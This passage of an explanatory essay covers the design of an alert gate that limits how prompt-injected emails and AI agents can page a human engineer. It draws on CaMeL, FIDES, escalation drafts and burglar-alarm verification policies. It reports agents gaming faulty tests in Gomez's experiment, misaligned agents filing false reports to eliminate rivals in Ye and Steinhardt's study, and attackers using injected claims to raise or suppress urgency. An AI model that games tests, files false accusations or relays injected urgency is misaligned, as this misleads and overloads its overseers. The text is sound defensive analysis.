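Approval requests would suffer even more, because most plans draw on something from outside. A coding agent that had read one page of public documentation would have to wait for the next day's summary to get its plan approved. But the gate can detect that an agent has stopped without relying on the agent's report, so it can issue its own notice to the Queue, limited to one per agent. The plan's text keeps its Digest label, and the engineer can see that outside material went into it. An agent can trigger such a notice by stopping on purpose, so the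 firm should never let one rise above the Queue.

The rule may also let an attacker lower a message's urgency, even one who can't raise it. An intruder who is deleting the payment database could first send the firm a harmless email about it. The server agent would read the resulting ticket and drop to Digest, so its accurate report of the deletions would wait until the next day. This is another reason to send the monitors' alarms directly to the gate. A monitor that takes only numbers as input doesn't process the email, so the email can't lower its label.

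### Keeping outside text away from the rest of the work

The firm can reduce these problems by limiting what each agent reads. It could have a separate model read customers' emails and fill in a form with two fixed fields, the product (one of six) and the kind of problem (one of eight). This model has no other tools, and the agent that handles the case sees only the form. The stranger can then send that agent only one of 48 possible messages, none of which contains an instruction, a deadline or a plea. Adding a free-text field for "other remarks" would let the stranger include these again.

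A stranger can still use the form to lie, by getting the reader to select "data loss". The selected value therefore keeps its Digest label, and any report that relies on it should carry that label too. Strictly, the agent that reads the form should also drop to Digest. The firm could exempt that agent's unrelated reports, on the grounds that a choice among 48 options gives the stranger little control over them. That exemption would be a judgement about risk, and the guarantee would no longer fully cover those reports.

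The firm can also start a new session for each task. A session that has never seen the website doesn't need to carry its label. If one item in twenty comes from outside and each session reads five items, 77% of sessions read no outside text. The new session must not inherit notes, files or memories from the old one without their labels, so the agent has to repeat some work or do without what it learned earlier.

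A more precise method labels single values instead of whole agents. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes one such design, CaMeL. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, extracts facts such as names and dates from untrusted texts. Conventional software then runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks the firm's rules before every action. If the program reads both a disk gauge and an email, the gauge figure keeps its higher trust label, and a message using that figure drops to the email's level only if it also uses the email.

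Labels on values must also account for decisions based on those values. For example, a program might page the engineer if an email mentions deletions. The page might contain only a disk reading, but the email's author still caused it to be sent. To catch this, the software has to treat every step that depends on the email as influenced by it. CaMeL has a strict setting that does this, but it lowers more labels.

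*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, which takes a related approach. Its agent plans as it goes, so it can react to what it finds. When a tool returns untrusted text, the system stores the text under a variable name and shows the agent only the name. The agent can move the text, for instance into a file, without reading it. The agent's own label falls only if it chooses to read the text. It can also ask an isolated model a narrow question about the text, and the answer has to fit a fixed format.

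Here is how the nearly full disk would fare under each arrangement:

| Arrangement | Level of the disk report | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One lasting label per agent | Digest | The report comes too late |
| Separate reader with fixed fields | Queue, if the firm makes the exception | The agent can't use what the form leaves out |
| New session for each task | Queue | The agent loses what it learned earlier |
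| Labels on single values | Queue | Special software, and less freedom to react to what a text contains |

These protections make agents less useful. CaMeL completed fewer tasks than an unprotected agent on AgentDojo, a set of office tasks with planted attacks. The loss is greatest when an untrusted text determines what the agent should do next, as in most customer support, because nobody can then write the whole program in advance. Both designs are also meant mainly to prevent harmful actions, such as sending a file to an attacker, so results on AgentDojo provide little evidence of how many needless pages the same labels would prevent.

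The obvious first step for the invented firm is to use new sessions, which require no new kind of software. The email agent can use a form for the most common requests. Labels on single values are worth the effort mainly for the server agent, which must search the web and may also be the only agent to detect a failing disk.

### Enforcing the limit at the boundary

An agent should not attach its own labels or apply its own ceiling, because a stranger may already have persuaded it. The software that delivers emails, web pages and tool results to the agent has to label them on arrival, and the gate has to read the labels from that software's records.

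Internet providers faced a simpler version of this problem. Any sender can mark a packet of data to request faster treatment. *An Architecture for Differentiated Services* (Blake, Black and colleagues, 1998, RFC 2475) makes the routers at a network's edge responsible for checking the mark. If a packet arrives from a network that has no agreement for better service, the edge router may reset the mark to the default. Routers further inside can then act on the marks without investigating each sender.

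The firm's mail server can do the same by ignoring a sender's "high importance" flag and labelling every outside email Digest. One check at the edge is enough for routers because they pass on a packet's contents unchanged. An agent turns the contents into a new message, so the firm also needs the minimum rule to preserve the label afterwards.

Outside tools can make similar requests. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way to connect AI applications to other companies' tools and data. In its June 2025 version, a server can attach a priority between 0 and 1 to the content it supplies, where 1 means the content is effectively required. This number helps an application choose what to show a model or a user. It doesn't page anyone by itself, but a careless developer could easily feed it into a pager. The same version requires applications to distrust an untrusted server's description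 of how its tools behave, and the gate should treat the priority number the same way.

*The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes a protocol in which a control program outside the agent determines when a person must step in. The agent cannot opt out, and the application built around it cannot suppress the request. Once a trigger fires, the program blocks further changes by the agent until a person decides or time runs out. The document is an Internet-Draft that one person submitted to the body that develops internet standards. It is a work in progress, not a standard, and this version expires in March 2027.

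Sato guards against agents that stay silent. For triggers such as an exhausted budget, the control program must rely on conditions it can observe, like a resource counter, and may not wait for the agent to report uncertainty. If the program steps in on these grounds when the agent has reported no uncertainty, it records the discrepancy for auditors.

The draft offers less protection against an agent that a stranger has persuaded to request a human's attention. If an agent marks its own request as requiring a human, the control program must escalate it, even if the firm's policy would have decided otherwise. Another trigger gives a request "critical" urgency when an agent finds evidence of the gravest kinds of harm in data it is allowed to read. A stranger could plant such evidence in a document. Sato recognises that false triggers could paralyse a system and gives guidance on limiting their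 rate, but the false alarms that get through still have the top level of urgency.

A firm could keep the useful part of this design by separating the decision to stop the agent from the decision to page an engineer. When an agent sends a request for a human, the control program stops the agent at once, which doesn't wake anyone. The gate then applies the minimum rule to decide how the request reaches the engineer. If the agent had read a stranger's email, its claim goes into the Digest, while the gate's own notice that an agent has stopped goes into the Queue.

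### Training agents to discount claims of urgency

AI developers also try to make the models themselves harder to fool. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, distinguishes the "principals" whose instructions count (Anthropic, the user and the business that deploys the model) from everyone else. Claude should treat any instructions in "conversational inputs", such as emails, web pages and tool results, as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take their presence into account but not simply obey them.

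Claude should also treat reports from other agents as information, including those from copies of itself that it directs. That would help in the example with three agents, because a model that treats a ticket as information has more reason to check where it came from. The protection is weaker for orders sent down to the other copies. The directing copy acts as their principal, so if a stranger's email fools it, its orders still reach them with a principal's authority.

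OpenAI takes a similar approach in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. In the 2025 versions, quoted text, attachments and tool outputs have no authority by default, and a model should treat instructions in them as information.

These rules deal with commands, but the email about the payment database contains only a claim. An agent can treat the claim as information, as both companies ask, and still conclude that it should wake somebody. The agent therefore needs good judgement about whether to believe the claim. Anthropic asks Claude to be sceptical of unreliable websites and warns that people may deceive it to provoke a harmful intervention. Such deception may be hard to detect within one conversation.

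The constitution also forbids Claude to create false urgency. A business may not have Claude manipulate users against their own interests, for example by inventing a deadline. This should keep an agent from exaggerating on its own initiative. But an agent that sincerely repeats a stranger's false deadline isn't deliberately deceiving anyone, so the ban does little about the laundered email.

A false alarm is also hard to train against because it looks like caution. Anthropic advises Claude to be wary of unverified text in a user's message that claims to come from Anthropic or the business deploying Claude, but less so if the text asks for safer behaviour. For example, a request not to swear is harmless to follow even if it is fake. A request to stop and fetch a human also sounds safe, but it interrupts the engineer. Similarly, when Claude has doubts about a task, Anthropic prefers that it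 raise concerns or decline to continue instead of taking drastic steps alone. That is sensible for one agent, but across 40 agents it could produce many messages.

The constitution (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues) generally favours judgement over strict rules, but it grants that clear rules make a model harder to manipulate. It says rules make most sense where errors are severe, where judgement may not be robust enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. At least the last condition applies to an agent's right to wake an engineer, because a stranger gains from any argument that persuades the agent to use it.

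The web version of the constitution carries a warning that Claude's behaviour may not always match it. It is uncertain how often trained models resist false claims of urgency, but related attacks still succeed. In the OpenAI example described earlier, an email that falsely claimed full authorisation worked in half of the tests. That email also told the assistant what to do, so the success rate for a claim alone could be higher or lower.

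A sender who keeps trying can get a false emergency past even a very well-trained agent. If an agent dismisses 99% of false emergencies and someone sends it 200 differently worded emails, the chance that at least one gets through is 87%, assuming the attempts are independent. The minimum rule keeps all 200 in the Digest, however persuasive they are.

Training is still useful because labels don't affect how a message is worded. The minimum rule only determines when the engineer sees it. A well-trained agent would write that an unknown sender claims someone is deleting payment data, so the engineer who reads the summary the next day would know how seriously to take the claim.

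## Letting real emergencies through from untrusted sources

The minimum rule keeps a warning from an untrusted source in the Digest even when the warning is true. The firm can let true warnings through without trusting strangers more by treating reporting and interrupting as separate rights. Every source may report, meaning the gate accepts its message, stores it and confirms receipt. Only some sources may interrupt without an independent check. For the others, the gate raises a message above the source's ceiling only after such a check supports it, a step called *promotion*.

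### What agents do when they can report

Agents often notice problems and don't mention them. In Gomez's experiment with faulty coding tests, agents voiced a concern about the tests in their reasoning or code comments in 44.3% of all runs. They raised one in the finished answer in only 11.8%, although nothing prevented them from including it.

Besides the three arrangements described earlier, Gomez tested the written policy by itself and a short instruction in the prompt. Each arrangement had 360 runs:

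| What the agent had | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| Neither a reporting tool nor a policy | 23.6% |
| A short instruction not to cheat | 16.9% |
| A reporting tool | 15.0% |
| A written policy against cheating | 9.7% |
| The tool and the policy | 5.3% |

The policy alone prevented more cheating than the tool alone, so a firm that only wanted honest code might start with the policy. But a policy doesn't reveal which tests are broken. Agents with the tool filed 154 reports, 153 of which identified the real fault. In the 720 runs where agents had the tool, monitoring alone found the fault in 38.2%, and adding the reports raised this to 48.3%. Agents used the tool in 26.4% of runs when they also had the policy, compared with 16.4% when they didn't.

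The instructions probably contributed to the effect. They told agents that reporting was always preferable to gaming the tests, so the effect of the tool without those instructions is unknown. The tool also didn't reduce cheating in every model. Gemini 3.5 Flash cheated in 13 of 45 runs with the tool alone and in 11 without it, and all the remaining cheating under the combined arrangement came from two Gemini models.

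These agents also didn't have to wait for a person after reporting, because they immediately got a receipt with a note that they needn't try any further. An agent that has to wait four hours after every report might learn not to report, particularly if its training rewards finished tasks. The agents also had no rivals, whereas Gomez cites other research in which misaligned agents filed false reports to eliminate competitors. And since no report could interrupt anyone, the experiment doesn't show how agents would use a right to page.

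The hypothetical firm can let an agent move on to another task while its report waits, so that the agent doesn't lose working time by reporting honestly.

### How a check changes the odds

Suppose outsiders send the firm 500 emergency claims a month, and one of them is real. Before any check, a claim has a 0.2% chance of being true. The gate then runs an automated check. For the email about the payment database, it could count the rows in the database and compare the number with the count an hour earlier. Assume that such checks pass 95% of real claims and 2% of false ones. In an average month, 0.95 real claims and 499 × 0.02 = 9.98 false ones pass, so the chance that a passed claim is real is

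0.95 / (0.95 + 9.98) = 8.7%.

The gate now runs another check with the same error rates, for example by looking up twenty old orders through the shop's website. If the two checks fail independently, 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90 real claims and 9.98 × 0.02 = 0.20 false ones pass both. The chance that a claim is real rises to

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.20) = 82%.

The firm has to decide how many checks a stranger's claim must pass before it wakes the engineer:

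| Rule for outside claims | Pages a month | Share of these pages that are real | Real emergencies delayed, out of 12 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page every claim | 500 | 0.2% | 0 |
| Page after one check | 11 | 9% | 0.6 |
| Page after two checks | 1.1 | 82% | 1.2 |
| Never page | 0 | – | 12 |

One check may be enough for a firm that is very worried about missing an emergency. Eleven pages a month would fit easily within a budget of four per shift, and the firm would be weighing the interruption against its own estimate of the harm rather than the stranger's. But ten of the eleven pages would be false, which invites the cry-wolf effect. A reasonable compromise is to move a claim to the Queue after it passes one check and to page someone only after it passes both.

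A claim that passes the same checks is more likely to be real if its source is right more often. Each check passed multiplies the odds that the claim is real by 0.95/0.02, or 47.5. If one in twenty of the server agent's emergency reports is real, passing a single check raises the chance from 5% to 71%. This makes it practical for the firm's own agents to wake someone despite their Queue ceiling, as long as the check reads something the agent cannot alter.

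These error rates are assumptions. The firm can measure how often a check passes false claims by running it on last year's false claims. To measure how often the check passes real emergencies, the firm has to stage some, because it has had too few. Claims that fail stay in the Digest, where later audits can look for missed emergencies.

A claim may start a check, but the sender must not supply what the check relies on. If the email links to a web page that supposedly shows the deletions, the gate ignores the link and picks a check from a list that the firm wrote in advance. Promotion is an exception to the minimum rule, because the stranger influenced the page by causing the check to run. The exception is safe only if the stranger can affect when the check runs but not its result. The page should therefore begin with what the check found and leave out the stranger's wording.

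The gate can accept evidence from the sender only if the sender would be unlikely to have it were the claim false. For example, a security researcher who says that the firm's customer records are for sale can send ten of them, and the gate can check whether they match ten unrelated customers. If no check on the list fits a claim, the gate has to leave the claim at its ceiling, and the firm should add a check when the same kind of claim keeps coming up.

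### When both checks read the same input

The jump from 9% to 82% depends on the checks failing independently. Suppose one check searches the database server's log for deletion commands, and the other asks a language model to read a dashboard that summarises the same log. If the shop also records customers' searches in that log, a stranger can type a few thousand deletion commands into the search box, send the email, and pass both checks without deleting any data.

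Let *s* be the chance that a false claim that has passed one check also passes the other. Independence means that *s* is 2%. The more the checks have in common, the higher it gets:

| *s* | Chance that a claim that passed both checks is real |
|---|---|
| 2% | 82% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 15% |

If one check repeats the other's reading, the chance stays at 9%, but the firm believes it is 82%. An attacker who has found the shared log can raise *s* to 100% for every email they send.

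For each pair of checks, the firm should ask whether an outsider could make both pass by changing one thing. Two language models that read the same email fail this test, even if different companies trained them. Counting rows and looking up old orders is a better pair, since an outsider would have to remove real data to make both pass, and then the claim of a deletion would be true. An intruder who already controls the database server could still hide a real deletion from both checks, so at least one check on such claims should compare the data with a copy on another machine.

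### Burglar alarms that need a witness

Police forces have used a form of promotion for decades. Like the stranger's email, a burglar alarm signals an emergency and is nearly always wrong. Blackstone, Hakim and Meehan (2020), in *Burglary reduction and improved police performance through private alarm response*, put the share of false alarms among American police responses to alarms at 94–99%. Some cities therefore adopted *verified response*, in which police come only after someone, usually a private guard on the spot or a person watching a camera, has confirmed a break-in.

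Salt Lake City introduced the rule in December 2000. Before that, police gave alarms low priority and took 40 minutes on average to arrive. Now a guard goes first, usually for $35, and police give the call top priority if the guard finds signs of a break-in. This extra step can bring help sooner. In Southern California, police took about two and a half hours to answer an unconfirmed alarm, but a guard arrived within 15 minutes and police within ten minutes of the guard's call.

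Blackstone and colleagues collected the number of false alarms that reached the police in eight cities:

| City | Year before the rule | Second year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milwaukee | 16,343 | 530 | −97% |
| Salt Lake City | 9,439 | 803 | −92% |
| Burien | 1,041 | 119 | −89% |
| Dallas | 57,307 | 31,358 (first year) | −45% |
| Breckenridge | 738 | 562 | −24% |
| Lakewood | 7,111 | 5,979 | −16% |
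| Aurora | 14,311 | 13,180 | −8% |
| Broomfield | 2,508 | 2,334 | −7% |

Broomfield rarely fined anyone for a false alarm and let its officers answer unconfirmed alarms when they had time, which probably explains why so little changed there. Salt Lake City charged $50 for the first false alarm and up to $400 for later ones. A rule that people can ignore without consequence prevents few false alarms, which is another argument for a gate that applies the ceiling itself.

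But a large drop in the false alarms police answer doesn't show that real emergencies still get through, since police who stop answering unconfirmed alarms will answer fewer false ones either way. In Salt Lake City, the number of valid alarms that police answered also fell, from 64 in 2000 to 5 in 2001. Some of the missing break-ins may have reached the police as ordinary burglary reports, and people also installed fewer alarms. Still, a filter that held back real emergencies would produce the same figures.

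To see whether burglars had taken advantage of the rule, Blackstone and colleagues compared Salt Lake City with nine cities that didn't have it, weighted to resemble Salt Lake City before the change. Salt Lake City averaged 560 fewer burglaries a year than this comparison, a difference equal to 26% of its burglaries in 2000. Other methods gave differences of 7% to 23%, and the researchers do not claim that the rule caused them. Burglaries in the city did not surge, with 2,169 in 2000 and 2,172 in 2005, but they did not fall either. SecurityInfoWatch's opinion column *Verified Response Law Isn't Working* complained after five years that the crime rate was no lower. Both the column and the study could be right if burglaries would have risen without the rule, but the evidence for that depends on how well the nine cities represent Salt Lake City.

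Police also reached the most urgent calls faster, in about five and a half minutes in 2002 compared with twelve in 2000, even though the city had fewer patrol officers. But the improvement came a year after the false alarms stopped, and responses in 2000 had been unusually slow, so the rule may explain only part of it.

British figures give more reason for doubt. IFSEC Insider's *ACPO delighted by new drop in false alarm calls* covers 2002, when police had begun to require confirmation technology in new and upgraded alarm systems. False calls fell by 30%, but genuine calls also fell by 28%, which the article describes as good news for customers. By these figures, about one call in ten was genuine both before and after. A filter that worked well should have raised that share. Perhaps burglars were less active that year, or perhaps the new systems held back real alarms about as often as false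 ones. The invented firm should track the share of its promoted claims that prove real, because a filter can prevent many pages while doing no better than chance at picking out real emergencies.

### The dispute over the few real alarms

From early 2006, Dallas required business alarms to be confirmed before police would respond. Alarm calls fell by 45%, business burglaries fell by 0.6%, and the police chief knew of no crime that the policy had caused. The city council still voted 11 to 4 to repeal it in September 2007, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Dallas Repeals Verified Response Policy* (2007). One council member said, "I'm worried about the 2.7 percent that's left," referring to the alarms that were not false. Alarm companies had lobbied hard for the repeal, and business owners complained about having to answer their own alarms in the middle of the night. *Dallas Repeals Verified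 Response* (McFadden, 2007) cites an industry association's figure that 90% of owners answered alarms themselves rather than hire guards.

Seattle adopted a similar rule in October 2024. KIRO 7's *Soon, Seattle Police won't respond to alarm calls without evidence* reports that police there had received 13,000 burglary calls from alarm companies in a year and linked fewer than 4% to crimes. VoterVoice's *Act before it is too late in Seattle!*, a campaign page against the change, asks readers whether they want to risk being part of the 4%. The question is fair, since 4% of 13,000 is 520 calls a year. The risk depends on how many of those calls a witness or camera can confirm in time, which the 4% figure doesn't show.

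The firm will face the same argument after its first missed emergency. Everybody will know about the one real warning that waited in the Digest, but not about the nights when false warnings didn't wake the engineer. The firm has an advantage over Dallas, though, because its check is automated and costs almost nothing, and no business owner has to get out of bed to do it.

Some checks do little to separate real emergencies from false alarms. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Responses to the Problem of False Burglar Alarms*, a guide for American police, lists false-alarm rates of 80% to 96% for alarms that companies had screened by listening to sound from the building. Phoning two of the owner's numbers before calling the police reduced false alarms by only 25% to 40%. The owner may be out of town and not know whether anyone is in the house. Similarly, the firm gains little by asking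 the email agent whether the stranger is telling the truth, because the agent has seen only the email.

Most of these rules exempt robbery and panic alarms, which a person sets off by hand, because a shop assistant facing a robber cannot go and find a witness. Alarm companies could exploit this exemption by classifying ordinary burglar alarms as "duress" alarms, so the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing advises cities to prohibit the practice. In Salt Lake City, most of the responses that remained in 2001 were to false panic, robbery and duress alarms, which were exempt.

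Fire services make exceptions according to how much harm a delay could do. Since July 2023, the Scottish Fire and Rescue Service has not sent crews to automatic alarms in offices, shops and factories unless someone confirms a fire or signs of one. Hospitals, care homes, hotels and private homes still get an immediate response, because people sleep there. The service reported the result in *Fire crews see reduction of 52 false alarm call outs every day*. London Fire Brigade's *Automatic fire alarms* describes a similar rule that applies only between 7 a.m. and 8.30 p.m. Watts (2022) surveyed English fire services in *Trends in fire false alarms and fire false alarm policies* and found that those with such policies attended fewer false alarms, but could not establish that the policies were the cause. For the firm, this suggests a short list of harms, such as danger to someone's life, for which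 a single quick check is enough.

### Withdrawing the response after repeated false alarms

Police can also respond to an owner's alarms until too many have been false. Los Angeles adopted this as a compromise in 2004. Owners are allowed two false alarms in twelve months, and after that police require confirmation before responding. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that alarm calls fell by about half in 2005, though the city raised its fines at the same time. In Scotland, alarm activations fell by 24% in the year after police set a limit on false ones, according to Professional Security's *Alarm drop*.

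The rules for England, Wales and Northern Ireland, set out in Watson's *Police Requirements & Response to Security Systems* (2017), combine both methods. New alarm systems must have confirmation technology, such as a second sensor that also detects movement. After two false calls within twelve months, the owner gets a warning letter, and after a third, police stop responding to the alarm. If the system has confirmation technology, the owner can have the response restored by fixing the cause and going 90 days without a false call, or by adding another method of confirmation. While the response is withdrawn, police will still come if a person at the scene reports an offence in progress, according to a summary of the policy by NSI, a certification body.

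A burglar could exploit such a rule by setting off a sensor three times, waiting for the police to withdraw and then breaking in. Under the British version, an activation without visible damage or entry counts as false unless someone proves otherwise. The firm faces a greater risk because an attacker can trigger its monitor remotely over the internet. If the payment monitor sends three false pages, the firm should therefore require a check before its next page rather than ignore the monitor.

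Burglar alarms are a limited guide here, mainly because most false alarms are accidents caused by insects, pets and forgetful owners. The police figures show that confirmation can remove a great many of these, but a stranger who wants to wake the engineer will look for the claim that the checks handle worst.

### Phones that call for help by themselves

Newer iPhones and Apple Watches try to detect severe car crashes. If the owner does not respond within 20 seconds, the device calls emergency services, according to MacRumors' *Apple responds to false crash detection report* (2023). Calling when there is no response makes sense because the driver may be unconscious.

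When a skier doesn't respond to a phone's crash alert, the phone is usually deep inside a padded jacket. Dispatchers in Summit County, Colorado, followed up all 71 automatic crash calls they received from four ski areas during one weekend in December 2022, and none involved an emergency, according to KUNC's *Colorado ski town emergency dispatch centers fielding dozens of automated 911 calls* (2023). In Cook County, Minnesota, where one dispatcher at a time handles such calls and also looks after the jail's inmates, an official estimated that staff had spent nearly 30 hours on false crash calls, according to Fox 29's *Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls*.

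Dispatchers usually checked by calling the phone back. This has the same weakness as the phone's own warning, because a skier who didn't hear the warning probably won't hear the phone ring either. In Summit County, a deputy then asked the ski patrol to look at the location, which is an independent check but a slow one. A skier quoted in Fox Business' *Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls* suggested that the phone cancel the call if it detects that its owner is moving again, which wouldn't depend on anyone hearing anything.

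These complaints come from ski towns and leave out the drivers who got help because of an automatic call. They are a reason to give less weight to silence in places where people often fail to answer, but they don't justify abolishing automatic calls.

### Pausing the agent while a check runs

A check takes time, and if the claim is true, the damage goes on in the meantime. The firm can pause the work that the claim concerns until the result arrives. A pause doesn't wake anyone, so weaker evidence can justify it. Gomez's agents never had to pause, so the experiment offers no help with this choice, and the firm has to reason from what each action does:

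| What the agent is doing | Effect of a one-hour pause | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting old backups | None | Pause at once |
| Writing code | The code arrives an hour later | Pause if the claim concerns it |
| Paying refunds | Customers wait | Pause if the claim concerns them |
| Moving a database | Half the data is in each place | Finish or undo the current step, then pause |
| Shutting out an intruder | The intruder carries on | Never pause on an outsider's word |

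An action can safely wait if the agent can resume it later without loss and nobody suffers much meanwhile. Irreversible actions, such as deleting backups, are often the easiest to postpone and the most valuable to stop. The firm should also pause as few actions as possible. After the email about the payment database, the gate might suspend the server agent's right to delete data for ten minutes while the agent keeps reading, measuring and reporting.

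If the server agent pauses whenever a stranger reports an emergency, strangers can interrupt its work. If each of the 500 monthly claims stopped the agent for ten minutes, it would lose 83 hours a month, or about 12% of its time. Someone who sent an email every ten minutes could keep it paused continuously, without waking anybody and perhaps without anybody noticing. An intruder might want this, because a paused agent cannot repair what the intruder breaks.

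To reduce the loss, the gate should combine claims about the same system into one check. It can also wait until a claim has passed one check before pausing anything, which cuts the 500 pauses to about 11 and the lost time to less than two hours a month. The agent keeps working during that check, so the check has to be quick. The firm can also cap the pauses outsiders cause at, say, 30 minutes a day for each agent. An attacker might use up this allowance with false claims before making a real attack. The firm would then lose the benefit of the pause, but the checks would still run and could still lead to a page.

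### When nobody answers

Every wait needs a time limit, and the firm has to decide beforehand what happens when it runs out. Otherwise an agent can stay paused all weekend, or a verified page can go unanswered because nobody is there.

| The gate is waiting for | Time limit | If the time runs out |
|---|---|---|
| The result of a check | 2 minutes | End any pause and put a notice of the failed check in the Queue |
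| The engineer to accept a page | 5 minutes | Page a second engineer, and after 5 more minutes a manager |
| Approval of an action that nobody can undo | End of the shift | The action does not happen |
| A decision about a verified emergency | 15 minutes | Take a protective step that people can reverse |

A check that doesn't finish is different from a check that finds nothing, because an attacker may have overloaded the database so that nobody could count its rows. The stranger's claim stays in the Digest, but the payment monitor can still page by itself if the database has stopped responding to customers.

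An unverified claim should never become more urgent because nobody has answered it. American alarm companies traditionally phoned the building and called the police if nobody picked up, even though an unanswered call may only mean that the building is empty. If the gate promoted unanswered claims, a stranger could get one promoted by sending it at night. When a page has passed its checks, however, silence is a good reason to try someone else, because the emergency doesn't depend on whether the first engineer is awake. The second attempt should use another route, such as a phone call through a different provider, in case the first engineer never got the page.

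Silence shouldn't count as approval of an irreversible action either, or an agent could get approval by asking when everyone is asleep. But the gate can take a reversible protective step without a reply. If two checks have confirmed that rows are disappearing from the payment database and three people have failed to respond, the gate can make the database read-only. Customers can't pay until someone reverses this, which may cost the firm a night's sales, but the remaining data survives. The firm should allow such a step only after both checks have passed, since otherwise a stranger could stop payments by sending an email.

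The people expected to answer need obligations too. Watson's rules require every monitored building to have at least two keyholders who can get there within 20 minutes. If keyholders miss two callouts in twelve months, police stop responding for three months. The firm can treat two missed pages as a fault in the rota and find out whether the engineer was ill, out of range or busy with another emergency, since it can't sensibly punish engineers by turning off their pages.

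With these rules in place, the 3 a.m. email triggers a row count. If the count is steady, the claim goes into the Digest and the engineer isn't woken. If rows are missing, the gate suspends the server agent's permission to delete data and looks up the old orders. If those are missing too, it pages the engineer at about 3:04. The page contains both results and the name of the account that is deleting the rows, so the engineer can cut off that account without first having to verify the stranger's claim.

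## Sharing out interruptions by track record and cost

A check can show whether a claim deserves a page, but staff and monitors may page without a check. On a bad day they will send more than the four pages a shift that the firm's engineer can judge well, so the gate needs a rule for whose pages go through. It can give each source a quota, favour sources that have been right before, or charge for interruptions.

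### Quotas that refill

Computer networks often enforce quotas with a *token bucket*. The gate adds *r* tokens an hour to a source's bucket until it holds *b* tokens, and takes one out for each page. If the bucket is empty, the message goes to the Queue. In *T* hours a source can spend the *b* tokens it had saved and the *rT* tokens that arrive, so it can send at most

*b* + *rT*

pages. Suppose the firm uses one bucket for all pages together, with *b* = 2 and one new token every four hours, and fills it whenever a fresh engineer takes over. A shift then has at most 2 + 0.25 × 8 = 4 pages. Any two hours have at most 2.5, which in practice means two. One bucket thus enforces both of the limits that the firm set for its engineer.

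Quotas for single sources don't protect the engineer when many sources send requests at once. If each of the 40 agents is allowed a burst of two requests to the Queue, a failure at the firm's cloud provider could lead them all to use their allowance in the same minute. The engineer would then face 80 requests, which at five minutes each would fill 400 of the shift's 480 minutes. Smaller quotas can block urgent pages. If 30 staff and monitors split four pages a shift equally, each could page once every seven or eight shifts, and a monitor that had used its page on Monday would have none left for an emergency on Tuesday.

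If the gate uses only a shared bucket, one badly configured monitor can empty it in a minute. The gate should therefore require two tokens for each page, one from the source's own bucket and one from the shared bucket. A monitor whose own bucket holds only one token can then use at most half of a full shared bucket at once. Verified emergencies go through even when both buckets are empty. The gate still deducts their tokens, so the shared count can fall below zero and unverified claims wait longer.

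Quotas are easy to build and explain, and a source cannot exceed its quota by claiming that its messages are urgent. But they give a monitor that is right 90% of the time the same allowance as one that is right 10% of the time.

### Scoring sources on their past reports

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) used three simulated environments to test what happens when AI agents can report each other and some are dishonest. In the first, agents advertised products on a social network and competed for users' votes. In the second, pairs of chatbots answered the same request and users picked the better answer. In the third, agents fished a shared lake. Each environment had rules, such as a ban on deceptive product claims, and any agent could report another for breaking them.

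Half the agents were misaligned. In the main version, the misaligned agents had trained on bad advice and insecure code, unrelated to advertising or fishing, while the other half had trained on good advice and secure code. Under the simplest rule, any report removed the accused agent, which then earned nothing more. The misaligned agents used reports to remove competitors. On the social network and among the chatbots, the rule removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones.

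In the lake environment, the misaligned agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that because overfishing shrinks everyone's catch, an agent there gains by reporting whoever overfishes, whereas in the other two environments it gains by removing any rival. The firm can apply this lesson before it scores any agents. Agents that compete for the engineer's time have a reason to file false reports, so it helps not to make them compete.

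Ye and Steinhardt then tried better rules. The first was to have a small language model check each report before removing anyone. A harsher version also removed the reporter if the report failed the check. The other two rules gave each agent a reliability score based on its earlier reports. With *v* reports that passed the check and *f* that failed it, the score is

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*),

which starts at 2/3. When an agent reports another, the gate-like program in the middle adds the reporter's score to a running total against the accused, and checks the accused only when the total reaches 2/3. A newcomer's report is just enough to trigger a check, while one report from an agent with a worse record is not.

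With this formula, an agent can send one false report for every two accurate ones and never drop below its starting score. Ye and Steinhardt therefore made the penalty grow, by replacing *f* with 3 × (1 + 2 + … + *f*). The first false report counts as three, the second as six and the third as nine:

| False reports so far | Score, equal weights | Score, growing penalties | Accurate reports needed to return to 2/3, equal weights | Accurate reports needed to return to 2/3, growing penalties |
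|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 4 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 6 | 36 |

An agent that files 300 reports can include 100 false ones and still keep its score at 2/3 or above under equal weights, but only nine under growing penalties.

To compare the rules, Ye and Steinhardt measured how well each one singled out agents that broke the environment's rules. Removing agents at random scores 1, and higher is better. These are the results with the agents that had trained on bad advice and insecure code:

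| Rule | Social network | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove every reported agent | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check the report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Check, and remove the reporter if the report fails | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Reliability score with equal weights | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Reliability score with growing penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

In the best case, a scoring rule removed half as many rule-abiding agents as the simplest rule while removing the same share of rule-breakers. Ye and Steinhardt also tested bad agents prompted to win at all costs or to misuse the reports. Growing penalties ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of environment and bad agent, and in eight of the 12 they required less checking than verifying every report.

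Removing failed reporters was the best rule when agents were explicitly prompted to use reports as a weapon, because those agents filed so many false ones. But it also punished good agents for honest mistakes and for mistakes by the small model that checked their reports. Among the chatbots in the table, it did worse than chance. A firm that doesn't know whether its false alarms come from malice or error should avoid a rule this harsh.

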